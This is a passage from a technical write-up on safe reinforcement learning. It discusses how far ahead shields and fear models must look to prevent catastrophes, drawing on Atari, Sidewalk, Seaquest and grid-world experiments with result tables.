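Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) tested how many failures a short look-ahead can prevent in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some were general, such as not losing a life, and others applied to one game, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault. They ran each of seven trained agents from 30 starting points and counted a property as satisfied only if all 30 runs were safe. Every agent violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 were satisfied by all seven.

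They then added the bounded prescience shield mentioned earlier, which blocks a move if no continuation in the game's emulator stays safe for a set number of steps. A three-step look-ahead fixed all the violated properties they considered simple, or "shallow", meaning that a safe strategy still existed at most 10 frames before any violation. In Assault, for example, the agent only has to stop firing. The shield also fixed some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied on most runs.

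These results give a rough idea of the radius needed for simple failures. After a blocked move, every continuation fails within the two remaining steps. If three steps of look-ahead are enough, H* is probably about 2 for these properties, and a fear model with a radius of 4 could warn the agent in time.

Even with a look-ahead of five steps, a DQN still violated 26 of the 43 properties on every run, and a stronger agent, IQN, violated 21. One property in Bowling is that the ball must not miss all the pins. The throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames earlier, so the shield would have to look hundreds of frames ahead to prevent it.

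This takes too much computation to be practical. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, which gives 5,832 possible sequences of three moves and about 1.9 million of five. In the worst case, the shield has to try them all. Labelling the last 300 states before a catastrophe takes much less computation, but in Bowling the ball would already be rolling in nearly all of those states. Only the labels on the few states before the throw would help the agent, and the classifier would have to predict a bad throw from those states.

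### When fear spreads too widely

A designer can also widen or narrow the danger zone by changing the fear score at which the penalty starts. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) varied this threshold in Sidewalk, a simulated environment where an agent has to reach a goal along a pavement. Stepping into the road ends the episode without a penalty, so an ordinary learner gets no direct sign that it has made a mistake.

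The researchers gave a memory network 38 examples of an agent approaching the road, each three steps long, and 38 harmless examples. During training, the network compared the agent's three most recent states with these examples. If the match with the dangerous examples exceeded a threshold, the agent received a negative reward. A low threshold penalises even a vague resemblance to an approach to the road, much as a wide radius would, while a high threshold penalises only close matches.

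| Fear signal | Average episode length (maximum 150) | Best average reward for reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.1 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.057 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.026 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.082 |
| Earlier method, based on single images | 60.8 | 0.028 |

Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a low threshold keeps the agent alive but makes it too cautious, while a high one leads it to take more risks and succeed more often. They compare the low setting to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people see danger in harmless situations. Their experiment is weak evidence about where to set the threshold. The results for the lowest and highest thresholds support their conclusion, but the middle threshold gave the longest episodes and the lowest rewards of the three. The agents also hardly ever reached the goal. Their average reward was at most about 0.001,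 compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy.

The earlier method gave a more informative result. It compared single images instead of sequences, and its fear signal never switched off. The agent lost about half a point per step wherever it was, so its best option was to walk into the road and end the episode. This is the same effect as penalising every state in a fully connected MDP, and the worst outcome of too large a radius.

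### Choosing a radius when the limits are unknown

In a large problem, nobody can calculate h or the clearance exactly, but h cannot exceed H*, which a designer can often bound from physical knowledge. If a car can always stop within three seconds and its controller acts ten times a second, H* is at most 30, and a radius of 32 satisfies the lower limit. Calculating the radius from the stopping time also adjusts it when the control rate changes.

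Where no such bound is available, the designer can estimate the radius in a simulator by restarting each recorded catastrophe from earlier and earlier points until a good controller recovers. The radius should exceed the largest number of steps, across all the recordings, between that point and the catastrophe. A weak controller makes this estimate too large, and a rare catastrophe missing from the recordings can make it too small.

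The upper limit is easier to relax than to measure. The proof of Theorem 1 works for any reference policy, not only an optimal one, and for any fear model whose scores are never negative. A designer can therefore record a competent driver, train a fear model at each candidate radius, and average its scores over the driver's runs. If an agent finds the best policy for the penalised reward, its average reward before the penalty is at least

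the driver's average reward − λ × the average fear score

Suppose that with λ = 0.5 the average score is 0.01 at a radius of 20 and 0.08 at a radius of 40. The agent then does worse than the driver by at most 0.005 per step with the smaller radius and 0.04 with the larger. The designer can choose the widest radius with an acceptable loss, as long as it is above the lower limit. The guarantee does not cover a learner that fails to find the best policy, such as one that keeps forgetting.

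If even the smallest useful radius makes the agent give up too much reward, the designer can lower the penalty weight instead. In the gold example, a λ below 0.2 lets the agent keep collecting the gold, but the penalty then only weakly discourages drifting towards C.

Another option is to choose an acceptable risk and let the distance follow from it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in a grid world where the agent can slip into lava. The designer sets the highest tolerable risk, at 0.01 or 0.001, and the shield calculates the risk of each action and blocks those above the limit, so the minimum distance from the lava depends on that limit. Suppose the agent can reach the lava only by slipping towards it on every step, and each slip has a probability of 0.1. It must then stay two tiles away for a limit of 0.01 and three for 0.001. Unlike a fear model, this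 method requires a model of the environment.

### One radius for several catastrophes

The right radius can differ greatly between dangers. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) varied the look-ahead of a shield in several small environments. The shield estimates transition probabilities from experience. It normally allows an action only if the agent could then stay safe for the whole look-ahead with at least 95% probability. The table gives the final policy's average reward, followed by its probability of an unsafe episode.

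| Look-ahead in steps | Crossroads | Gravity | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57, 40.1% | 24.61, 47.1% | 14.50, 8.2% |
| 25 | 9.57, 40.1% | 22.16, 21.5% | 14.89, 8.3% |
| 75 | 9.57, 40.1% | 13.55, 6.9% | 14.89, 8.3% |
| 100 | 5.12, 0.0% | 8.27, 4.0% | 14.89, 8.3% |
| 200 | 5.12, 0.0% | 1.24, 1.5% | 14.89, 8.3% |

In Crossroads, the agent's first choice commits it to one of two roads for 100 steps. Extending the look-ahead from 6 steps to 75 made no difference, but extending it to 100 removed the risk. In Gravity, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in, so each extension reduced both the risk and the reward. In Aircraft, where the agent has to avoid another plane that changes altitude at random, the length of the look-ahead hardly mattered. The shield seldom found an action that met its standard and usually fell back on actions close to the safest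 available.

Goodall and Belardinelli also found large differences between games when they used the same 30-step look-ahead for all of them. Violations during training fell by 97% in KungFuMaster but by only 21% in the racing game Enduro. They ran each game only once, and the length of the look-ahead may not explain the difference.

A single task can contain dangers on different timescales. In Seaquest, the submarine can touch a fish within a few steps or run out of oxygen after a long dive. Suppose the surface is 20 steps away. With 19 steps of oxygen left, the submarine can no longer surface in time, so the radius for running out of oxygen must be at least 21. Lipton and colleagues' radius of 5 would mark this danger long after the submarine could have escaped it. But a radius of 21 would also penalise the submarine for being anywhere near the fish it has to shoot.

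Cart-Pole has a milder version of the problem. Its catastrophes include the pole falling and the cart running off its track. A fast cart near the end of the track can be unable to avoid catastrophe even while its pole is still upright.

One solution is to give each type of catastrophe its own radius. The definition already measures the distance to each catastrophe c separately, so it needs only a small change. A state s is dangerous if

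d(s, c) < k_c for some c in C

where k_c is the radius for catastrophes of that type. The argument for the lower limit then applies to each type separately, with h taken over the states from which that type is unavoidable. For Seaquest, k_c could be 5 for fish and 21 for oxygen.

Another solution is to match the look-ahead to what the agent is doing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose between options, which are courses of action lasting several steps. A learned critic estimates the probability that an option will finish safely, so longer options get a longer look-ahead. In simulated city navigation, this made training considerably safer than a shield that checked single steps, with similar task performance. The critic could still miss a catastrophe that develops after the option ends.

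Using a separate radius for each type of catastrophe would also require the catastrophe detector to identify the type of each catastrophe as well as detect it. Each type would need its own fear model or its own output from a shared one, and the rarest types would have the fewest training examples.
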